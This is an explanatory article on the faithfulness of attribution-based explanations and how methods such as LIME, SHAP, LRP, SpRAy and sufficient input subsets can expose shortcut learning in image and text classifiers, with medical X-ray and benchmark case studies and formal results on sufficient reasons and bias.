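# Faithful explanations and the detection of spurious correlations in AI models

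## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a model

Machine-learning models often give accurate answers without any explanation. Research on explainable AI, also called interpretability, tries to explain how the models reach those answers. Many of its methods point to a few words of a text or a region of an image as the evidence for a decision. Such an explanation is faithful if the model actually used that evidence. Faithfulness matters most when a model gets right answers for a wrong reason, because a faithful explanation should reveal that reason.

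In a well-known example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks patients only by hospital already scores 0.861.

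To test whether the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. The network was evidently learning to recognise the hospital. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two, and heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

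Those heatmaps come from the network that identifies the hospital, not from the pneumonia classifier, and the token was only one cue among many. In a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A simpler, hypothetical case is a pneumonia classifier that uses only the token. A heatmap that marks the token accurately shows what this model used, even though a radiologist who has circled a cloudy patch in the lung would call it wrong. If the heatmap marked the cloudy patch instead, it would match the radiologist's judgment but misrepresent how the model made its decision.

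### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The link between the token and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning that an input feature and the label are correlated in the data but the correlation has no meaningful connection to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines a correlation with the label as spurious if the feature is not among those relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which the waterbirds mostly appear against water. Which feature is spurious depends on the task. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird, and the bird is spurious if the task is to classify the habitat. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because the definition does not depend on the correlation's strength.

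Some of these correlations exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Most arise by accident, but researchers also put them into datasets on purpose to study what models do with them.

A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that the model never uses, and in that case there is no shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ from it systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to distinguish stars from moons using images in which stars are always in the top right or bottom left and moons are always in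 the other two corners. The network does well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes change position. It had learned to classify by location, and nothing in the training images indicated that it should use shape instead.

Failure on new data is not a dependable sign of a shortcut, though. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. But they also found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in the new images, so some of the remaining performance may rest on shortcuts too. Chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, provide a clearer example. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray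 Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a classifier for collapsed lungs, which scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Drains accompany collapsed lungs at almost any hospital, so a test at a new hospital could easily miss the problem, even though the classifier performs worst on patients who have not yet been treated. This is a major reason to examine what a model uses as well as how often it is right. It also favours the definition of Steinmann and colleagues, which is based on what the model relies on rather than where it fails.

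### Explanations that select evidence

An evidence-selecting explanation picks out part of the input, or some of the model's internal features, as the basis for the decision. One of the two broad ways to produce such an explanation is post hoc, by running a separate procedure on a trained model. Most of these procedures are attribution methods, which score each input feature by its importance to the output, and four of them come up often.

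- Gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate how strongly the score for a class responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and display the result as a heatmap, or saliency map.
- Integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Multiplied by the change in each feature, these sums give scores that total the difference in output between the two.
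- LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch words or image patches off at random, record the model's outputs, and fit a simple linear model to them that counts the variants nearest the original most heavily. The weights of the linear model are the explanation.
- SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory: they add the features one at a time, note how the expected output changes at each step, and average each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

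Integrated gradients exist because the plain gradient can miss a feature that the model uses. Take the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient is zero at x = 2 even though the whole output is due to x.

Carefully designed methods can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both baselines at 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because the other input is always larger along the straight path from the baseline and so never sets the output. Shapley averaging gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function would settle the choice. Sun's (2026)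 thesis on explaining language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still lists gradient, LIME and Shapley methods among the main ways of highlighting the input.

The other route is to build the selection into the model. In a select-then-predict model, one part selects evidence and a second part predicts from that selection alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for text and called the selected piece a rationale. For a beer review with five stars for looks, the rationale might be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The two parts are trained together, without labels showing which words to select. Training penalises inaccurate ratings, long selections and scattered selections.

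Many researchers have considered rationales faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the words the selector chose. We still know little about how the selector chose them. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) dispute this claim of faithfulness because the selector may pass the answer to the predictor through the pattern of words it selects.

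Both routes can show only evidence that is located in a particular part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes any sepia-toned photograph as "retro", a rule that the presence or absence of a patch cannot express. Hospital cues pose a similar difficulty in practice, because Zech and colleagues found them spread over most of the image.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

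*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, in terms that much of the field now uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The two heatmaps of the token-reading classifier differ in this way. An explanation can have either property without the other. A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), also warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the task. For example, a correct argument for pneumonia is based on the lungs, regardless of what the model looked at.

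Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, it gives the judge a false reason to trust the prediction.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with its help because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. Sun therefore treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

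When a model has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation of its predictions can look implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME, an explanation method, marked the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important. These words have no bearing on religion, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word helped the classifier predict the class. A developer who chose among explanation methods by how sensible their output looked would have rejected LIME.

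Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short of the full model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input. This suits the search for shortcuts, because a method can be wrong about many decisions and still be useful if it is right about the ones the shortcut drives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds the condition that a check on an explanation must be one the explanation could fail.

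### Three standards of comparison

To grade an explanation, researchers need something to compare it with, and the choice decides what they end up measuring.

The most convenient standard to compare an explanation with is evidence marked by people. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) scores a heatmap by its overlap with the region where an expert located the disease, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. For text, the usual measure is agreement with words that annotators highlighted, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists among the measures of plausibility. Lei and colleagues also measured agreement with people when they reported that 96% of the words their model selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance.

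Such scores measure only plausibility, because the markings record what a person would use, not what the model used. For the token-reading classifier, the false heatmap would get the top score and the true one would get zero. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot supply the right answer even in principle, because anyone who already knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. Overlap can also be high for reasons unrelated to the decision. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that a heatmap of a breast scan may cover a lesion because of the structure of the image or the preprocessing. Low overlap is just as ambiguous, since the heatmap may be wrong or may correctly show that the model uses the surroundings.

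*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests whether heatmaps for medical images overlap with radiologists' markings and, separately, whether covering the highlighted patches changes the model's output. Every vision-language model in the study (a model that takes both images and text) failed at least one test, while the classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed them all.

A planted shortcut gives a firmer standard. Researchers add an artificial cue to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether the explanation identifies it. This tests the explanation against a known fact about the model. The confirmation is essential because a model may ignore a cue in its training data. It is uncertain how far success with an artificial cue carries over to accidental ones. Even artificial cues differ from one another. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*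 reports that noise spread over a whole image shows up in a network's earlier layers, while a red square shows up in its later ones.

For most models in use, the correct explanation is not known, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They chiefly use erasure tests, which remove the parts of the input that an explanation selected, or keep only those parts, and measure how the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues were sceptical of these tests from the start, because an image with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the model's score.

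### Four questions for each case

Whether an explanation would have exposed a shortcut depends on several things that a single score tends to run together. Four questions separate them:

1. Does the model use the shortcut?
2. Does the explanation select it?
3. Does a person who does not expect it notice it?
4. Does the explanation leave it out when the model does not use it?

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires independent evidence of whether the model uses the shortcut. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, heatmaps often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. The style of these markers differed between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative sources. The researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This result confirms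 that the heatmaps correctly identified the markers as something the model uses.

An explanation that selects features of the input is of little use if nobody recognises what those features are. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the emergency department's X-rays from those of the inpatient wards at Mount Sinai, which it did without error. They were experts looking for problems, but they discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one set of files was stored with inverted colours and carried distinctive text. A user who expects a heatmap to highlight the lungs, and does not know about the token in the corner of the X-ray, may well mistake a bright spot there for noise.

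A faithful explanation should also avoid false alarms. Sundararajan and colleagues state as an axiom that if a model's output does not depend on a feature, the attribution to that feature is zero. Suspicion alone is a poor guide to which features a model ignores. *DDxBasis* (2026) examines suspected shortcuts in a chest X-ray classifier by comparing its AUC on pairs of patients where the suspected cue favours the right ranking with its AUC on pairs where the cue favours the wrong one. For the position from which the X-ray was taken, the gap was 0.225, a clear sign of reliance. For rotation of the film, which leaves black corners in the image, the gap was 0.046, below the threshold of 0.05 fixed beforehand, and filling in the corners barely changed it. A heatmap that marked those corners would have led the developers to pursue a fault that the classifier did not have.

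## Watermarked horses and other shortcuts found with heatmaps

The hope that explanations can expose shortcuts rests on a few well-known successes. Researchers often call these shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces, and failed when he could not see them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the term as equivalent to relying on a shortcut.

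The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small patches in each area of an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. They did almost equally well on horses. The network's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images of a class above the rest, was 81.6%, and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5%.

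The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a source tag, a small copyright watermark in the lower left corner. The researchers searched the dataset and found similar tags on about 20% of the horse images. The tagged pictures came from a single online collection of horse photographs, and nobody had noticed the pattern in years of using the benchmark.

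To confirm the finding, they edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The classifier also labelled a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture. Across the test images, it recognised a much larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. Nobody had suspected the tag until the heatmap highlighted it, and the edits confirmed that the classifier relied on it.

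### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the model's output and works backwards to the pixels:

1. Run the image through the model and record how strongly each neuron is active.
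2. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to the model's output, f(x).
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed.
4. Add up the shares that each neuron receives, and repeat until the relevance reaches the pixels.

If neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j, which has relevance R_j, then the relevance of neuron i is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

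where k runs over all the neurons that feed into j. Each neuron hands on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores add up to f(x). This is the conservation rule.

An explanation can satisfy the conservation rule and still be wrong. Suppose one input contributes 3 to the output and another contributes −1, for a total of 2. LRP gives the inputs scores of 3 and −1. A rule that ignored the signs and split the output in proportion to the size of each contribution would give 1.5 and 0.5. Those scores also add up to 2, but the second input now seems to support a decision it opposed. Bach and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to show that many different explanations satisfy the conservation rule and that some are misleading.

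LRP is a family of rules, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different ones for their two classifiers. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spread relevance evenly over each patch, which made its heatmaps coarser. Some of the visible difference between the two sets of heatmaps therefore comes from the choice of rules, which is another reason the edits matter.

### Clustering the heatmaps

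Someone who checks only a few heatmaps can easily miss a shortcut, because the heatmap of an image without the cue may look sensible. A fifth of the horse images have tags, so a random sample of five has about a one in three chance of containing none. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset.

SpRAy first shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, 20 by 20 in this study, and links each one to those most similar to it, forming a graph. A matrix W records the links, and a diagonal matrix D records how many links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, indicate how many groups there are. If the heatmaps fall into four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump,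 called the eigengap. A person then has to examine each group to work out what its members have in common.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse images into four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, on the hurdles of show-jumping courses in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tagged ones, so the groups reflected how the classifier used the images and not just how they looked.

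But the researchers already knew about the tag. Better evidence for SpRAy is a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue. SpRAy isolated a small group of aeroplane images whose relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. The researchers then tried other ways of making the images square, such as mirroring the content, cropping, or filling the strips with random noise. Every alternative lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. The size of that drop is hard to interpret because noisy borders are also unlike anything in the training data, but the fact that every alternative lowered the score is good evidence that the padding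 mattered.

Researchers still use the method. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans, clustering both the scans and their LRP heatmaps, then averaging the heatmaps in each group. As with the aeroplanes, the shortcut comes from how people prepared the images, in this case by skull-stripping, the routine removal of everything but the brain from a scan.

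SpRAy gave much less encouraging results in a stricter test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it to identify which images contained a known cue. In the hardest version, each dataset had 1,000 images and the cue matched the class in 98% of them, which left only 10 images in each of the two groups that broke the pattern. SpRAy labelled almost every image correctly when the cue was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. When the cue was the boldness of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. When the cue was gender, in a task about hair colour, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

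The watermark was harder to find than the horse tag, because every photograph had one and only its boldness varied. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They could check the results against the true labels, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut could not do.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures in this study may have been discoveries of other shortcuts. In one dataset of tissue images, it grouped the images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped the photographs by background colour. The classifiers may have relied on these cues too, but there were no labels to check this against. SpRAy seems better suited to suggesting shortcuts to test than to establishing which images a particular shortcut affects.

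### Wolves, huskies and snow

A heatmap helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Ribeiro and colleagues studied this with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf was in front of snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise.

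The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, all correct except those for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

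This is a large change for a small study, though some of it may come from looking at the pictures a second time, since no comparison group did so without explanations. The task was also unusually easy, because snow is simple to recognise and the two errors suggested it so clearly that 12 students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. The experiment shows that people can understand a shortcut when an explanation highlights it, but it gives little evidence about whether they can find one that nobody planned. Researchers later ran controlled tests with users who did not know what to look for.

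### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Before making any heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the published COVID-19 detectors they examined relied on shortcuts. The detectors had learned from positive and negative X-rays that came from different sources, so any difference between the sources also distinguished positive X-rays from negative ones. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the developers had shared instructions for making their models but not the models themselves, so the researchers recreated them, training hundreds of variants.

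One of their datasets combined 408 positive images, many from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from the National Institutes of Health. These networks lost half of their performance on new X-rays from hospitals in Spain, and simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so milder cases alone did not explain it. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did much worse on the other dataset.

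The heatmaps suggested why performance fell. They came from a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline X-rays instead of using one. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the corners and edges of the image, or the diaphragm.

The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. They had learned from the X-rays alone, so their changes showed how the two sources differed, not which features the classifiers used. The classifiers reliably switched their predictions when given the altered images, so they must have used some of the altered features, but this test could not show which ones.

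Manual edits, such as the marker swap, could separate them. In one pair of images, the swap lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, roughly a millionfold increase in the odds. Of 1,000 random patches, none had a larger effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. The heatmaps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the log odds by 6.57, and only four of 1,000 random patches raised them more.

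Markers and shoulders are easy to edit because they are in a particular place, but other cues affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines COVID-19 datasets with networks that each detect one kind of cue. Differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals assembled. A heatmap would be a poor way to find such a cue, since no region is sharper or duller than the rest. The detectors show only that a shortcut is available in the data, not that a given classifier uses it.

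### From a few heatmaps to a general claim

An edited image shows what affected one prediction, and a heatmap describes one prediction. Developers usually want to know what a model does in general, and people tend to get there by looking at a few examples and generalising informally. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, examined how well this works. The name is short for "explanation summary", a rule that predicts what attribution scores a certain kind of word will receive. They judge such a rule by three measures:

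- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is the probability that a score drawn at random would fall outside that range, so a vague rule has low sharpness.

The first example is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, which suggests that strongly positive words push the model strongly towards a positive classification. The rule that every word more positive than "memorable" scores at least 0.48 covered 1.6% of the words and was right for only 3.1% of those. To be right 90% of the time, the rule had to allow scores from −0.01 to 1, which shows little more than that positive words rarely push the model towards a negative classification. The natural assumption that words such as "the" and "of" score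 close to zero held only 64% of the time.

Looking at more examples helped less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of forming rules from 1, 10 or 30 reviews. With 10, only one combination produced a rule with a validity above 80%. With 30, making a separate rule for each word produced more than 500 rules, and similar words had very different ranges. Choosing a varied set of examples, as Ribeiro and colleagues had recommended for text, generally lowered validity because common words were under-represented. The researchers then spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand. These covered every word and were right for 89% of the words in new reviews, but they were so broad that a random score would have satisfied them about 74% of the time.

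For the horse classifier, a comparable rule would be that the tag receives more relevance than the rest of the image whenever it is present. The rule would apply to only about a fifth of the horse photographs, and a researcher could count how often it held. This count would not test the attribution scores themselves, so if the heatmaps are unfaithful, a rule can describe them perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

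## The smallest sufficient evidence: an admissions rule and image classifiers

Heatmaps are open to doubt because nobody can say exactly what a pixel's correct score would be. For a small enough classifier, researchers can define a correct explanation and check it against every possible input. They can then ask whether a correct explanation must reveal a shortcut.

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) answer this for classifiers whose features are all either true or false. They explain a decision with sufficient reasons, which are sets of the case's characteristics that fix the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer do if any one characteristic is removed. A decision can have several sufficient reasons, and their sizes can differ.

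One of their examples is a college that admits applicants who have good grades and who also pass the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown:

admit = grades AND (exam OR male OR rich hometown)

Gender and hometown are protected features, meaning the decision should not depend on them. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. His two sufficient reasons for admission are {good grades, male} and {good grades, rich hometown}. Lisa is from a rich hometown, has good grades and passed the exam. Her sufficient reasons are {good grades, passed exam} and {good grades, rich hometown}.

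A decision is biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. Bob's admission is biased because the college rejects Nancy, who has the same grades and exam result but is a woman from a poorer town. Lisa's admission is not biased, because anyone with good grades who passes the exam gets in. A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is biased, so the admissions classifier is biased even though its decision about Lisa is not.

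### When a reason must reveal a bias

Darwiche and Hirth prove two theorems that connect bias to sufficient reasons:

- **Decisions.** A decision is biased if and only if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.
- **Classifiers.** A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

To prove the theorem about decisions, suppose that a decision has a sufficient reason with no protected feature. Changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same and is not biased. Now suppose that the decision is not biased. No change to the protected features can reverse it, so the unprotected characteristics alone determine it. Removing any superfluous ones leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

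One half of the theorem about classifiers holds because a biased classifier makes some biased decision, and every reason for that decision contains a protected feature. The other half starts from any reason that contains a protected feature, such as Lisa's {good grades, rich hometown}. Good grades alone do not guarantee admission, or the hometown would be superfluous, so the college must reject someone with good grades, such as Nancy. If Nancy had a rich hometown, the whole reason would apply and the college would admit her. Two applicants who differ only in a protected feature would then get different decisions, so the classifier is biased. A reason for Lisa's decision, which is itself fair, therefore proves that the classifier is unfair to someone else.

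The same theorems apply to shortcuts if the shortcut feature replaces the protected one. Any correct reason for a decision that depends on the shortcut must include the shortcut. If a decision does not depend on it, a correct reason may leave it out, even if the classifier uses the shortcut for other decisions.

### "Disease if tag or lesion"

Consider a hypothetical X-ray classifier that reports disease if the image contains a hospital tag or a lesion. There are only four kinds of patient:

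| Tag | Lesion | Output | Sufficient reasons | Does the output depend on the tag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Healthy | {no tag, no lesion} | Yes |
| No | Yes | Disease | {lesion} | No |
| Yes | No | Disease | {tag} | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Disease | {tag} and {lesion} | No |

When a patient's image contains both the lesion and the tag, "lesion" is a correct sufficient reason, and no reason is shorter. A radiologist would also find it plausible. But a developer who saw only this explanation would learn nothing about the tag. Erasing the tag would not reveal its effect either, because the lesion would remain and the output would stay the same.

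The decision for a patient with only the tag reveals the shortcut, because {tag} is its only sufficient reason. The decision for a patient with neither also depends on the tag, but the reason includes the tag's absence, which a heatmap has no obvious way to mark.

Fewer patients expose a spurious correlation when it is stronger. Suppose the classifier reports disease in 1,000 patients, of whom 980 have both features, ten have only the lesion and ten have only the tag. A method that chose the lesion whenever it was present would give 1,000 correct explanations, only ten of which would mention the tag. A small random sample could easily miss all ten, as with the tagged horses. Looking at the classifier's mistakes would be more efficient, because a healthy patient classified as diseased must have the tag and no lesion. The husky on snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment was a mistake of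 this kind.

### When the tag and the lesion always occur together

The two theorems assume that every combination of features is possible. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) studies what happens when some combinations cannot occur. Suppose that no patient can have a lesion without a tag or a tag without a lesion, and that the classifier now reads only the tag. A lesion then guarantees a tag and therefore the output, so "lesion" is a correct sufficient reason for the output even though the classifier does not read it.

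Ignoring a constraint can also hide a bias. In one of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, an adoption agency records whether each of two prospective parents is the same race as the child, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the comparison between the parents is a protected feature. The agency approves the couple if both parents match the child, or if neither matches the child but the parents match each other. When all three are the same race, the only sufficient reason seems to be that both parents match the child, which looks fair. But two people who both match the child must also match each other, so among the combinations that are possible, the rule approves every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race couple.

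Cooper and Bousdira deal with this by rejecting a reason if another reason covers all the same cases and more. In the adoption example, "the parents match each other" also covers couples who match each other but not the child, so it replaces the reason that looked fair. The method cannot separate a tag and a lesion that always appear together, because they cover exactly the same patients. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run the model on images that never occur in the data, such as a healthy lung with a tag pasted beside it. Off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in training, cause problems for many tests of explanations, but they are necessary here.

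### Why not list every reason?

A complete list of reasons would expose the tag even in a patient who also has a lesion. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is much harder than testing a single decision for bias. A feature is in every sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. For a tag that is either present or absent, checking this takes one extra run of the model. Finding out whether a feature is in at least one sufficient reason can require searching a vast number of combinations. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, even for classifiers in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class.

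The list of sufficient reasons can also be too long to write out. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found that a decision tree's classification of one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Some of them differed in many pixels, so a single reason was a poor guide to the rest. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is also hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the problem is NP-complete for decision trees and belongs to a class thought to be harder still for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network.

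For some classifiers, it is possible to avoid listing every sufficient reason for a decision. Darwiche and Hirth combine them into one formula, the complete reason. For Lisa, this is "good grades and either a passed exam or a rich hometown". If the classifier is available as a suitable logical circuit, they can compute this formula in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many reasons there are. Researchers have translated some types of neural network into such circuits, but large image classifiers need a different approach. *FAME* (2026) computes sets of features with a formal guarantee for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small photographs. Exact methods are intractable in this setting, so the sets may be larger than necessary, but *FAME* includes a way to measure by how much.

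### Finding sufficient pixels by backward selection

Researchers who work with large networks usually settle for an approximation. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced sufficient input subsets, small sets of features that keep the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when a neutral value replaces everything else. For images, that value is the average of each pixel over the dataset. The algorithm works backwards from the whole image:

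1. Hide each remaining pixel in turn and record the model's confidence.
2. Permanently hide the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is hidden, keeping a record of the order.
4. Starting from the blank image, restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the sufficient input subset.

The algorithm can then hide this subset and look for another among the remaining pixels. Carter and colleagues prove that this recovers every branch of an "or" rule if the branches share no features, so it would find both the tag and the lesion for the patient who has both. But it would miss one of Lisa's reasons, because both include good grades, and once the algorithm has hidden those, the remaining features aren't enough to admit her.

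A sufficient input subset also carries a weaker guarantee than a sufficient reason, because it has to preserve the decision for only one way of filling in the hidden pixels rather than all of them.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to two standard benchmarks in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. One of them, CIFAR-10, contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". With a confidence threshold of 99%, the average subset for each of their three types of network was between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or roughly 22 to 26 pixels. To most people, these subsets look like scattered coloured dots.

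ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Backward selection would have taken about four billion runs of the network for each image, so the researchers used gradients to estimate which pixels mattered least and hid 100 at a time. With a threshold of 90%, the network Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average, ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of these pixels were near the borders of the image. The subset for a pizza was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, the one for a giant panda included bamboo, and the one for a traffic light was in the sky.

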